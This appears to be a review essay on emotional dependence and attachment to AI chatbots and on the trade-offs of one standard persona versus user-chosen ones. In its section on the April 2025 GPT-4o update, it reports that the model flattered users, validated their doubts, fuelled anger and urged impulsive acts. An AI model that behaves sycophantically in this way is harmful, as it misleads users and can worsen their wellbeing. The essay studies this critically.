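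Many studies blur these distinctions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use, discusses eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Five of them borrowed their approach from addiction research even though they were examining attachment. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) measured dependence among 666 Chinese adults with six indicators, including distress, impaired control and feeling understood. A satisfied user might also report feeling understood. Measuring hours of use can't replace such questions, because the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment for one person and the main way of coping with distress for another, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out.

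### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, which produced more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes and one of three types of conversation, making nine combinations:

- **Mode:** text with ChatGPT's default behaviour, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive.
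- **Conversation:** any topic, a daily personal prompt (such as what the participant was most grateful for), or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

Comparing the two voices is close to comparing personas, since one was designed to be warmer than the other. The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The first version, from March 2025, stressed differences that the revised version no longer supports. For example, it reported that people with the neutral voice ended up 0.07 points less dependent than text users on a five-point scale, and people with the engaging voice 0.11 points less. Even if real, these differences would be tiny. They also came from comparing people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, which partly undoes the randomization because the mode affected how long people talked.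 Someone who typed to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day was an unusually keen text user, but speaking to it for that long was less exceptional.

With about 327 people per mode, the trial could reliably detect a difference in dependence of roughly 0.1 points, so the lack of an average effect makes a large effect on the typical participant unlikely. But the typical participant was at little risk. People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and after the first week their dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change because everyone used a chatbot.

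#### Heavier use and worse outcomes

Participants could talk for longer than five minutes, and daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. At the end, those who chose to talk more were lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Participants who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive tended to be more dependent on it.

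None of this shows whether heavy use or dependence came first. Heavy use may create dependence, but someone who feels distressed without a chatbot will also open it more often. Something else may also cause both. A man whose closest friend moves abroad in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for his loneliness on the first day doesn't account for that change. The direction is also unclear for trust, because people who have come to need something have a reason to think well of it.

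The random assignment partly tests whether extra time causes dependence. People assigned the engaging voice talked to the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes for text users. If extra time alone created dependence, the engaging-voice group should have become more dependent, but the trial detected no such difference. This is only mild evidence against a simple effect of time, because about two minutes a day is a small difference and the voice itself may have reduced dependence.

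### Five weeks of emotional conversations

In a study of more intensive use, Chandra and colleagues had 89 people discuss personal or social matters with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day in July and August 2024. Another 60 people used AI and the internet as usual. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, earlier AI use and mental health conditions, and deliberately recruited many lonely people.

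Attachment rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the usual-use group, a difference of 33 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 64 points, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. Percentages also exaggerate changes at the bottom of a scale, since going from 1 to 2 is a 100% rise and going from 4 to 5 is only 25%. At the end, when rating whether they had developed an emotional attachment to AI, the active group averaged 2.2 out of 5 and the usual-use group about 1.4. Most people still disagreed with the statement, although one ChatGPT user wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

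People could become more attached over five weeks without becoming measurably more dependent. Thirteen of the 89 active users and nine of the 60 others, about 15% of each group, had at least one of five symptoms of dependence, such as withdrawal or loss of control. The overall dependence score also changed by almost the same amount in both groups, with a difference of −0.7 percentage points (95% interval −12 to 10).

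Active users also reported benefits. On a scale from −2 (much less comfortable) to 2 (much more comfortable), they rated the change in how they felt about using AI for various purposes:

| Purpose | Active group | Usual use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a difficult social situation | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Talking about health | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Managing stress | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
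| Reflecting on life or relationships | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Companionship | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

People became more willing to seek help from a chatbot, but not more willing to befriend one. The clearest harm was that the two groups differed by 0.35 points in how strongly they agreed that AI had made their mental health problems worse, though both averaged below 2 ("disagree") out of 5.

One of the study's suggested activities was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so some of the attachment may have come from following instructions. Active users rated their assigned chatbot, while the others rated AI in general, so their ratings are not directly comparable. Among active users, increases in attachment correlated with increases in perceived human-likeness (r = 0.43), but since both changed over the same weeks, either could have led to the other.

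Other research has found larger benefits. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 university students to a 12-week conversational AI programme, group therapy or a waiting list. The AI programme reduced anxiety and improved well-being and life satisfaction more than either alternative, and these advantages were still present three months later. The programme was a psychological intervention, so an ordinary chatbot might not do as well. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions can reduce loneliness as much as interaction with people can. However, Guingrich and Graziano detected no effect of Replika on loneliness over three weeks. Making every chatbot colder to prevent dependence might therefore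 take something useful from many people who would never have become dependent.

### A small group of heavy users

Averages can hide harm that falls on a few people, and emotional use of ChatGPT seems to be concentrated among a few users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Some came from randomly chosen users of its voice mode and others from "power users", who were among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. To protect privacy, only a language model read the conversations, checking for 25 signs of emotional engagement, such as loneliness, requests for support or the chatbot's use of a pet name. Most users' conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

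The researchers also received 4,076 survey replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely than other respondents to regard ChatGPT as a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. People chose whether to answer. The survey also appeared only on the website, while the voice mode had first been available only on phones, so some of the most attached users may never have seen the survey.

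In a separate set of almost 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. These users had chosen the mode themselves, so the humanlike voice may not be the cause; people who want to talk about their feelings may prefer to speak. When Fang and colleagues assigned the mode at random, voice made no significant difference to dependence.

A trial of that size could, however, miss a serious effect on a small group. Suppose that 1% of users are prone to dependence, and that an engaging persona raises their scores by 2 points on a five-point scale but affects nobody else. Each mode in the trial would have included about three such people, and the average would have risen by only 0.02 points, too little for the trial to detect. But ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 1% of them is 4 million people. To detect such harm, researchers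 would need to know beforehand which users are likely to be prone to dependence.

### Does loneliness lead to chatbot use, or follow it?

Loneliness was consistently correlated with dependence on chatbots in the few studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* that measured dependence as an emotional bond. But most research on the subject surveys people only once, and *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) notes that such surveys cannot show whether distress came before or after AI use.

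Following people over time helps. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year. They asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at any one time, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Folk and Dunn also used two measures of loneliness, which gave different answers:

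| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | Not significantly |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, which both measures support, is stronger than the evidence that chatbots may then make them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the second finding the more surprising and important one. A single question measures isolation imprecisely, so two people who give the same answer may not be equally isolated, and the more isolated one will probably use chatbots more. Chatbot use would then predict later isolation even if it had no effect, because heavier users would already have been more isolated than their answers showed. A broader and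 more stable measure is less prone to this error, and the effect was not significant with that measure.

Folk and Dunn asked about events, such as breakups and house moves, that could have caused both loneliness and chatbot use, but slower changes are harder to rule out. Someone who is gradually losing touch with friends might start talking to a chatbot in spring and feel more isolated by summer for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

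The effect may also depend on how much other company a person has. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. They may have sought support because they were already unhappy.

In *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection?*, Folk (2025) compares AI companions to junk food, which satisfies people briefly but harms them in the long term. Kirk and colleagues, who assigned personas at random, similarly suggest that AI designed for immediate appeal may keep people coming back without giving them what human relationships normally provide.

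### Anthropomorphic tendency and attachment anxiety

People with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphize feel more connected after talking with a chatbot, according to a 2025 study by Folk and colleagues, cited by Fabes and colleagues. This fits the idea that people feel accompanied only when they sense that someone is there. But feeling connected after one conversation is not attachment or dependence, and it may benefit a lonely person.

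Personality may also matter. In *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, Petrova (2025) describes research linking neuroticism to stronger bonds, although the bonds seemed to be based more on habit and trust than on deep feeling.

Heng and Zhang come closest to testing whether anthropomorphic tendency is a moderator of dependence. In March and April 2024 they surveyed 504 Chinese users of conversational AI, with an average age of 22.5. They measured attachment anxiety (wanting closeness but fearing abandonment), emotional attachment to the AI, problematic use and, with a seven-item scale, anthropomorphic tendency. Everything correlated with everything else:

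| | Attachment anxiety | Emotional attachment | Anthropomorphic tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment | 0.50 | – | – |
| Anthropomorphic tendency | 0.48 | 0.69 | – |
| Problematic use | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Anxious people reported more problematic use, and the association was stronger among those with a stronger anthropomorphic tendency. The published coefficients imply these average scores for problematic use, on a scale from 1 to 5, where low and high mean one standard deviation below and above average:

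| Anthropomorphic tendency | Low attachment anxiety | High attachment anxiety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.44 | 1.60 | 0.16 |
| High | 2.28 | 2.93 | 0.65 |

Emotional attachment followed the same pattern. Each extra point of anxiety was associated with 0.24 points more attachment on the seven-point scale when the tendency was low, and 0.65 points more when it was high. Among people with the same emotional attachment to the AI, most of the link between anxiety and problematic use disappeared. Heng and Zhang take this to mean that anxious people use AI problematically largely because they become attached to it.

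#### How strong is the evidence for moderation?

The moderation is statistically clear but small. Heng and Zhang call it moderate, but their test statistics imply that it accounts for only about 1.6% of the variation in problematic use and 1.2% in emotional attachment. Anthropomorphic tendency itself was a much stronger predictor. At average anxiety, people with a high tendency scored about 1.1 points higher on problematic use than people with a low tendency.

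Some of the moderation could come from the scale. People with a low tendency to anthropomorphize averaged about 1.5, and the lowest possible score is 1, so the least anxious among them had little room to score lower. That alone would shrink the difference in the top row of the table.

The measure of the tendency to anthropomorphize is a bigger problem. One of its items, "I think AI is alive", is about AI, whereas the IDAQ covers oceans, cars and animals. The item is therefore closer to an opinion of the technology these people were already using. Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot over several months may come to think of it as alive, in which case the supposed cause would partly be a result of the attachment. The correlation of 0.80 between emotional attachment and problematic use also suggests that the two questionnaires measured much the same thing in this sample, whereas attachment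 and dependence diverged in the study by Chandra and colleagues.

Heng and Zhang recommend that developers screen for people with attachment anxiety and offer them less humanlike products. Their survey cannot support this, because it found that the link between anxiety and problematic use varied with anthropomorphic tendency, which doesn't show how a chatbot's design affects people. Anxious people who see AI as alive might become just as attached to a less humanlike chatbot, or they might lose a source of comfort without any benefit. A trial of the recommendation would have to measure whether the less humanlike chatbot reduced anxious people's dependence and whether it left them lonelier.

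## What one standard persona costs and what it secures

Developers usually train one character into a model and offer it to everybody. Giving anxiously attached people a less humanlike chatbot would depart from that practice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the drawbacks the single character has for users now and the benefits they would lose without it.

### How a model gets its character

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) counts tone, personality and reply length as part of a model's behaviour, so the company shapes them with the same methods it uses for accuracy and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on ideal responses from people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, and training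 makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave.

The last layer is the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. This also makes personas easy to compare, because the developer can give two groups of users the same model with different instructions.

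### Two personas on one model

In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a relational persona with a non-relational one on Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot that gives information and advice and produces images, videos, slides and reports. In December 2025 the platform randomly assigned 4,865 newly registered users to the relational persona and 4,721 to the non-relational one, and kept each person on the same persona for 18 days. One of the researchers works for the company that runs the platform.

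The relational prompt described a trusted confidante who acknowledges the user's feelings before answering, says "we" and asks how the user feels about the conversation. The prompt meant to be neutral described an authoritative, stoic character who answers first and explains later, keeps sentences short and avoids words such as "maybe". The experiment therefore compared two strong characters and doesn't show how a milder default would have done.

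People with the relational persona had 24.2% more chat rounds (a user's message and the chatbot's response), started 8.1% more sessions and created 12.3% more files. These differences are small in absolute terms because most people hardly used the service. The average user had 1.7 sessions in 18 days, and the relational persona added about 2.3 chat rounds per person. Some of those rounds may be almost automatic, since a chatbot that asks how things are going invites a reply.

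The percentages are also less precise than they look. The main analysis assumes that the number of chat rounds varies between users about as much as a random count would, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.3. The actual standard deviation was 41, because a few people chatted far more than the rest. The published margin of error for chat rounds is therefore about ten times too small. A simpler analysis in the same paper avoids this problem and puts the true increase between about 7% and 41%. The evidence for extra files is weaker, because it held up in the simpler analysis only after the researchers capped the most extreme totals.

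#### Does the effect depend on why people came?

Li and colleagues sorted users by their opening message. Someone who asked the chatbot to edit a photo had come with a task, someone who wished it a merry Christmas had come to socialize, and someone who asked for notes on magnetism had come for knowledge. Users wrote this message before the assigned persona had replied to them, so the persona could not have influenced it. These were the relational persona's effects in the first session:

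| Purpose of the opening message | Users | Chat rounds | Session length | Files created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | 3,960 | +0.7% | +6.5% | +2.5% |
| Socializing | 3,248 | +16.0% | +10.8% | +2.8% |
| Seeking knowledge | 1,884 | +15.9% | +17.2% | +18.7% |

Li and colleagues report no significant effects for people who came with a task. People who came for knowledge chatted more and produced significantly more files. People who came to socialize also chatted more, but they didn't produce significantly more files.

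This is the right design for finding a moderator, since the researchers assigned the persona at random and recorded the purpose beforehand. But an effect that is significant in one group and not in another may not differ significantly between the two. The paper's test finds no significant difference between the groups for session length, and the one it finds for chat rounds relies on the margins of error that are too small. Based on the paper's averages and standard deviations, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between task users and either of the other groups about one time in ten. Purpose may well matter, but this experiment leaves that uncertain.

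The contrast also faded after the first session, as the numbers of chat rounds and files rose regardless of why people had come. Sessions that began with socializing became 49.4% more frequent, but the share of users who had any rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so a small number of people probably account for much of the increase.

Li and colleagues conclude that giving everyone the same persona may not be the best policy. Their results support this in a narrow commercial sense. In the main analysis, the relational persona didn't significantly reduce chatting or files in any group, so a company that wanted more of both would give it to everyone. Matching personas to purposes pays only because every reply uses computing power, so extra conversation costs the company money.

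The study measured consumption, not users' welfare. For someone who came to socialize, conversation is the whole point of the service, and a count of files can't show whether they enjoyed it or stayed up too late. The study also did not record whether answers were right, whether people felt lonelier afterwards or whether they finished what they set out to do.

It also did not measure anthropomorphic tendency. Someone who names his car may open a chatbot just to crop a photograph, and someone who finds the idea of a machine with feelings absurd may still say good morning to it. A user's purpose can also change from one visit to the next. In one of the paper's examples, a user orders a product image for a coffee brand, returns 40 minutes later with a personal problem, and later asks a factual question about the Philippines. Fitting the persona to the purpose would have meant changing it twice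 for the same person.

### When one mistake reaches everyone

A shared default can also fail in a way that has little to do with differences between users. According to OpenAI, the GPT-4o update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score, and OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70,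 so training will favour flattery without anyone intending it.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. No release test measured sycophancy, the model did well on prepared test questions, and the small group of early users liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. Approval ratings are a poor way to find this kind of harm, since people may enjoy being agreed with.

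OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

Offering several personas instead of one makes the largest failures much less likely but smaller ones more common, provided the personas' flaws are independent. Suppose each new persona has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that testing misses. If 500 million people share one persona, there is a 5% chance that all of them will encounter the flaw. If they are divided equally among ten personas, the chance that at least one persona is flawed rises to 40%, but the flaw will usually affect only 50 million people. The expected number of people affected is 25 million in both cases.

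Even that benefit requires the personas' flaws to be independent. Much of the scale of the April failure came from users sharing one model. OpenAI's mistake was in training that model, so ten personas made by writing ten system prompts for it would probably all have been too agreeable.

### Losing a familiar persona

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

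*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that carried the hashtag. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work. Some did both, and more than half did neither. The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners were writing for an audience, so the percentages describe a protest rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

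Some protesters objected more to having no say than to the new model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, posts that described the change as forced were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but the share expressing grief or attachment stayed between 13% and 17% however strongly the writer complained of coercion. Having no say and losing a companion therefore seem to be separate grievances, and a developer could address one without the other.

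*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the largest study of such losses, in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's update abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children. OpenAI had announced its update, GPT-5, in advance.

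| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. The mental health figure is based on words such as "depressed", not diagnoses, and only on posts that expressed a loss. The rise in negative posts may also overstate how much users' moods changed, because an unpopular update draws complaints to a forum while contented users stay away. De Freitas suspects that the reactions reflect both how companies design the apps and the kind of people who post, who may, for instance, have fewer friends offline.

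In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) examined online communities of people who use AI companions. They found that how people make sense of losing a companion depends on how final the loss seems, whom or what they hold responsible, and how much they anthropomorphize the companion. Their method is suited to finding such patterns but doesn't measure how strong they are. The findings do suggest that an update might only annoy one user but leave another grieving.

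This evidence counts against sudden change more than against a single persona. Replika's users each had their own companion, and one update still altered them all. A company could also give everyone the same character and leave it unchanged for ten years. In practice, though, defaults change often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Complaints about the loss of GPT-4o helped to shape GPT-5.1, which OpenAI retired on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* reports that De Freitas argues in a separate paper that abrupt updates can make a companion an unreliable source of comfort, which may turn a secure attachment into an anxious one.

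OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In announcing the decision, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million, and the figure understates the model's appeal if it includes people on free accounts, who could not select it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) casts doubt on that explanation.

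The episode also shows a drawback of having one default, because OpenAI had to make a single decision for users it would affect differently. Boles describes GPT-5 as reportedly less sycophantic and less warm than GPT-4o. That was probably an improvement for someone whose delusions GPT-4o had encouraged, but it may have been a loss for someone who had used its warmth to get through a bad year.

### Whose preferences shape the default?

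A standard persona may also suit some cultures better than others. Training on user ratings could cause this even if nobody intends it. If four fifths of the ratings come from people who like an informal tone and one fifth from people who find it rude, pooled ratings will reward informality, and the model will be informal with everyone. When OpenAI conceded that one default cannot suit every preference, it also said it was looking for ways to collect broader feedback so that ChatGPT would better reflect cultural values around the world.

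That admission doesn't measure any bias. The six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues comes closer to doing so. Humanlike features that increased reported trust in Brazil seemed to reduce it in Japan, though these national comparisons were exploratory. Attachment to a warm persona also occurs in more than one culture. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions to the arrival of GPT-5, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a model that felt "like a friend of my heart", and an English-speaking user who felt they had lost a companion. These comments are selected illustrations, so they can't show where such feelings are more common.

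If cultural differences prove large, a developer could set a different default persona for each country or language, such as one for Japan and another for Brazil. This would account for differences between national averages but not for the much larger differences among people in the same country.

### The case for a standard character

A single character is easier to test. If a failure occurs in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n test conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations, a developer needs about 3,000 test conversations. If users can adjust five aspects of the persona, each with three settings, there are 243 combinations, and testing each one as thoroughly would take about 730,000 conversations. The true figure would be lower because many failures would appear in several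 combinations, but a smaller test could miss a rare failure that occurs only when a very warm manner is combined with very short answers. Outside research is also more widely useful when the character is shared, because a trial of the default persona then provides evidence about the chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

Testing one character thoroughly still requires testing for the right thing. The sycophantic GPT-4o was a single default and passed.

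One standard persona also makes it easier to hold a company to account. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that as AI becomes more capable, people need a clear public framework for how it should behave. Anyone can compare such a document with what the chatbot does. If a standard chatbot encourages a teenager to stop taking medication, the company has to defend the product it gave to everyone, but if each user has a different persona, the company can reply that the conversation reflected that user's settings. A journalist or regulator who tries to reproduce the answer may also get a different one. However, this accountability depends on a published standard, and one standard can govern many personas. The company also has to meet the standard, and in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully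 reflect" the document.

Users benefit from a shared default persona because they can compare their experiences. A person whose chatbot has begun to call every idea brilliant may believe it, or may wonder whether they have somehow encouraged it. If strangers with quite different ideas have received the same praise, the person can tell that the chatbot is the cause. OpenAI monitored user feedback over the weekend of the April update and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. If the flattery had affected only one persona in fifty, far fewer users would have complained, and the company might have attributed their complaints to individual taste. But even with a shared default, users' experiences differ. ChatGPT can remember details about each user, and OpenAI found that in some cases this memory made the sycophancy worse.

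A standard persona also requires no information about individual users. The company doesn't have to ask whether they are lonely, guess their attachment anxiety from how they write, or keep a record of either. This protects users from misuse of the information and from mistakes in it. Such mistakes would be common, because IDAQ scores only weakly predict how one person will respond to a language model.

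Finally, a single persona can give everyone the same values. Users get the same honesty about a failing business or a lump in the breast whether they are rich or poor, confident or frightened. This is the strongest reason for a standard persona, because a company that adjusted the persona's honesty to each customer would have a clear commercial incentive to tell pleasant falsehoods to the people who like them most. But the argument only supports uniform honesty, so a developer could accept it and still offer many tones of voice.

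### Can the values stay fixed while the manner changes?

The leading developers say they want something like this. Anthropic wants its Claude models to be like a person who has sound values of their own and also excels at their work, according to its *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). In the same document, Anthropic hopes that Claude will interpret itself in ways that keep it "stable and existentially secure", as quoted in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). OpenAI's rules let users shift tone and style implicitly, for instance by how they write, but require an explicit instruction to change a principle such as truthfulness, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Model Spec evolves into comprehensive framework for AI behavior*.

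A good doctor speaks differently to a child and to a colleague but gives both the same diagnosis. If chatbots can likewise adapt their style without changing the facts, for example by leaving out emojis for people who dislike them, the complaint that one default can't please everyone is much weaker.

In practice it is hard to change a chatbot's manner without also changing its values. The relational prompt on Agnes AI was supposed to change only how the chatbot communicated, but it also ranked other goals above truth. It told the chatbot to put calming an upset user ahead of being right, and to make people feel understood "above all else". The non-relational prompt had a less obvious problem, because removing "maybe" from an uncertain answer changes the claim. Training can also change more than manner, even when the instructions don't ask for it. Five models trained to sound warmer while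 keeping the facts the same made more errors. And GPT-4o became sycophantic although its written values had not changed and the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy the whole time.

A developer can check whether the tones differ only in manner by having the model answer the same questions in each one. The error rate, the share of false beliefs the model endorses and the strength of its warnings should all stay the same. A tone that fails this check should not be available to anyone, whatever their preferences, so the defenders of a common standard are right on this point.

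Passing the check would still not answer the objection about attachment and dependence, because a chatbot could cause those harms even if everything it said were true. The harms would come from its warmth, its questions and its readiness to talk at any hour, all of which count as manner. Suppose a developer holds firmly to one value, that the chatbot should serve each user's long-term interests. A warm, talkative persona may serve that value well for a recently widowed man who has stopped eating, while a plainer one may serve it better for a student who has begun to cancel plans with friends to talk to the chatbot. The same value then requires two manners, and a single persona would fail one of these people.

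A tone that adapts to each user would also lose some of the benefits of a standard persona. If the chatbot becomes warmer whenever someone writes emotionally, there are many more versions to test, and two users can no longer be sure they are using the same one. The chatbot also responds to signs of the user's state of mind without having been asked to. The student might not get the plainer manner, because she may well write the more emotional messages of the two and so prompt the warmer tone.

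## When users choose the persona themselves

A chatbot that guesses which tone to use can misread the user. Letting users choose avoids the guessing and gives them the control that many of the GPT-4o protesters felt they had lost. The largest chatbot companies already offer some choice, though their controls differ a good deal.

### The controls in late 2026

ChatGPT has more ready-made options than Claude or Gemini. Users can keep Default, which OpenAI's help page describes as clear and neutral, or pick one of six other personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI announced finer settings on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists these as warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each of which users can set to More, Default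 or Less. The seven personalities and four settings make 567 combinations, and users can also write their own instructions.

Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces the removal of Claude's ready-made Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles, along with the menu that held them. Styles that users wrote themselves become "skills", which users start by typing a command. These skills are off by default, so users lose their custom styles unless they enable them. Users can also write standing instructions for all their conversations or for a single project, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains.

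Gemini relies mostly on free text too. Users can edit, delete or switch off their saved preferences, and a label usually appears when Gemini has used them (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Gems are customized versions of Gemini with their own written instructions (Google, *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps*). In Docs and Gmail, users can give Gemini separate instructions, which can include a preferred tone (Google, *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*). Pal (2026) reported in *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* that in July Google was testing controls for the energy, warmth, formality and speed of Gemini's voice. Companion apps such as Replika typically go further and let users shape the character itself, including its name and appearance.

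### What a setting changes

According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT personality affects how the chatbot communicates but not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. It also doesn't control the style of everything ChatGPT writes, so someone who has chosen the Cynical personality and asks for a job application should get an ordinary one. Turning warmth down should make replies more emotionally neutral without making them shorter or less complete.

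But the company's own examples show that changing the tone can easily change the content. Asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, Default begins with "Technically… maybe", Efficient with "Possible but limited" and Candid with "Short answer: not really". All three are defensible, and longer answers follow, but a user who reads only the first line will get a different impression from each. OpenAI recommends Candid when "sugarcoating would get in the way", which implies that some of the other personalities sugarcoat.

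Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm reduces its accuracy less than training it to be warm, so the differences in accuracy between ChatGPT's personalities may be small. Someone who turns up the warmth has no way to check, because the help pages give no error rates for the different personalities.

### Choosing an avatar or being imitated

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested two ways of making a companion chatbot feel personal. One gave users visible control over its appearance, and the other had it imitate their language style without telling them. They recruited 185 Americans online and analysed the 162 who remained after exclusions, mostly for technical errors. Everyone chatted for ten minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

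The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three avatar conditions and one of two language styles:

- **Avatar:** no picture, a choice of seven ready-made animals, or a picture generated from the user's own description, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses".
- **Language:** a fixed style that was helpful, friendly and moderately formal, or an adaptive one. For the adaptive style, software analysed the user's last five messages for features such as pronouns and articles, then told the model how to sound in its next reply.

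Participants then rated the chatbot on seven outcomes, each on a five-point scale. The table gives the estimated share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

| Outcome | Avatar | Language style |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport | 4.0% (p = 0.013) | 1.1% (p = 0.093) |
| Satisfaction | 1.2% (p = 0.138) | 3.5% (p = 0.009) |
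| Human-likeness | 0.0% (p = 0.470) | 2.7% (p = 0.022) |
| Personalization | 0.0% (p = 0.438) | 1.9% (p = 0.046) |
| Trust | 1.7% (p = 0.089) | 1.6% (p = 0.056) |
| Engagement | 2.2% (p = 0.057) | 1.3% (p = 0.072) |
| Social presence | 1.9% (p = 0.080) | 0.6% (p = 0.151) |

People who had the fixed style were more satisfied, by about 0.35 standard deviations, and found the chatbot more humanlike and more personal. They even rated it more adaptive than the version that adapted to them (4.14 versus 3.74). Brandt and Wang call this the adaptation paradox and suggest that a style that shifts from one reply to the next makes the chatbot seem incoherent.

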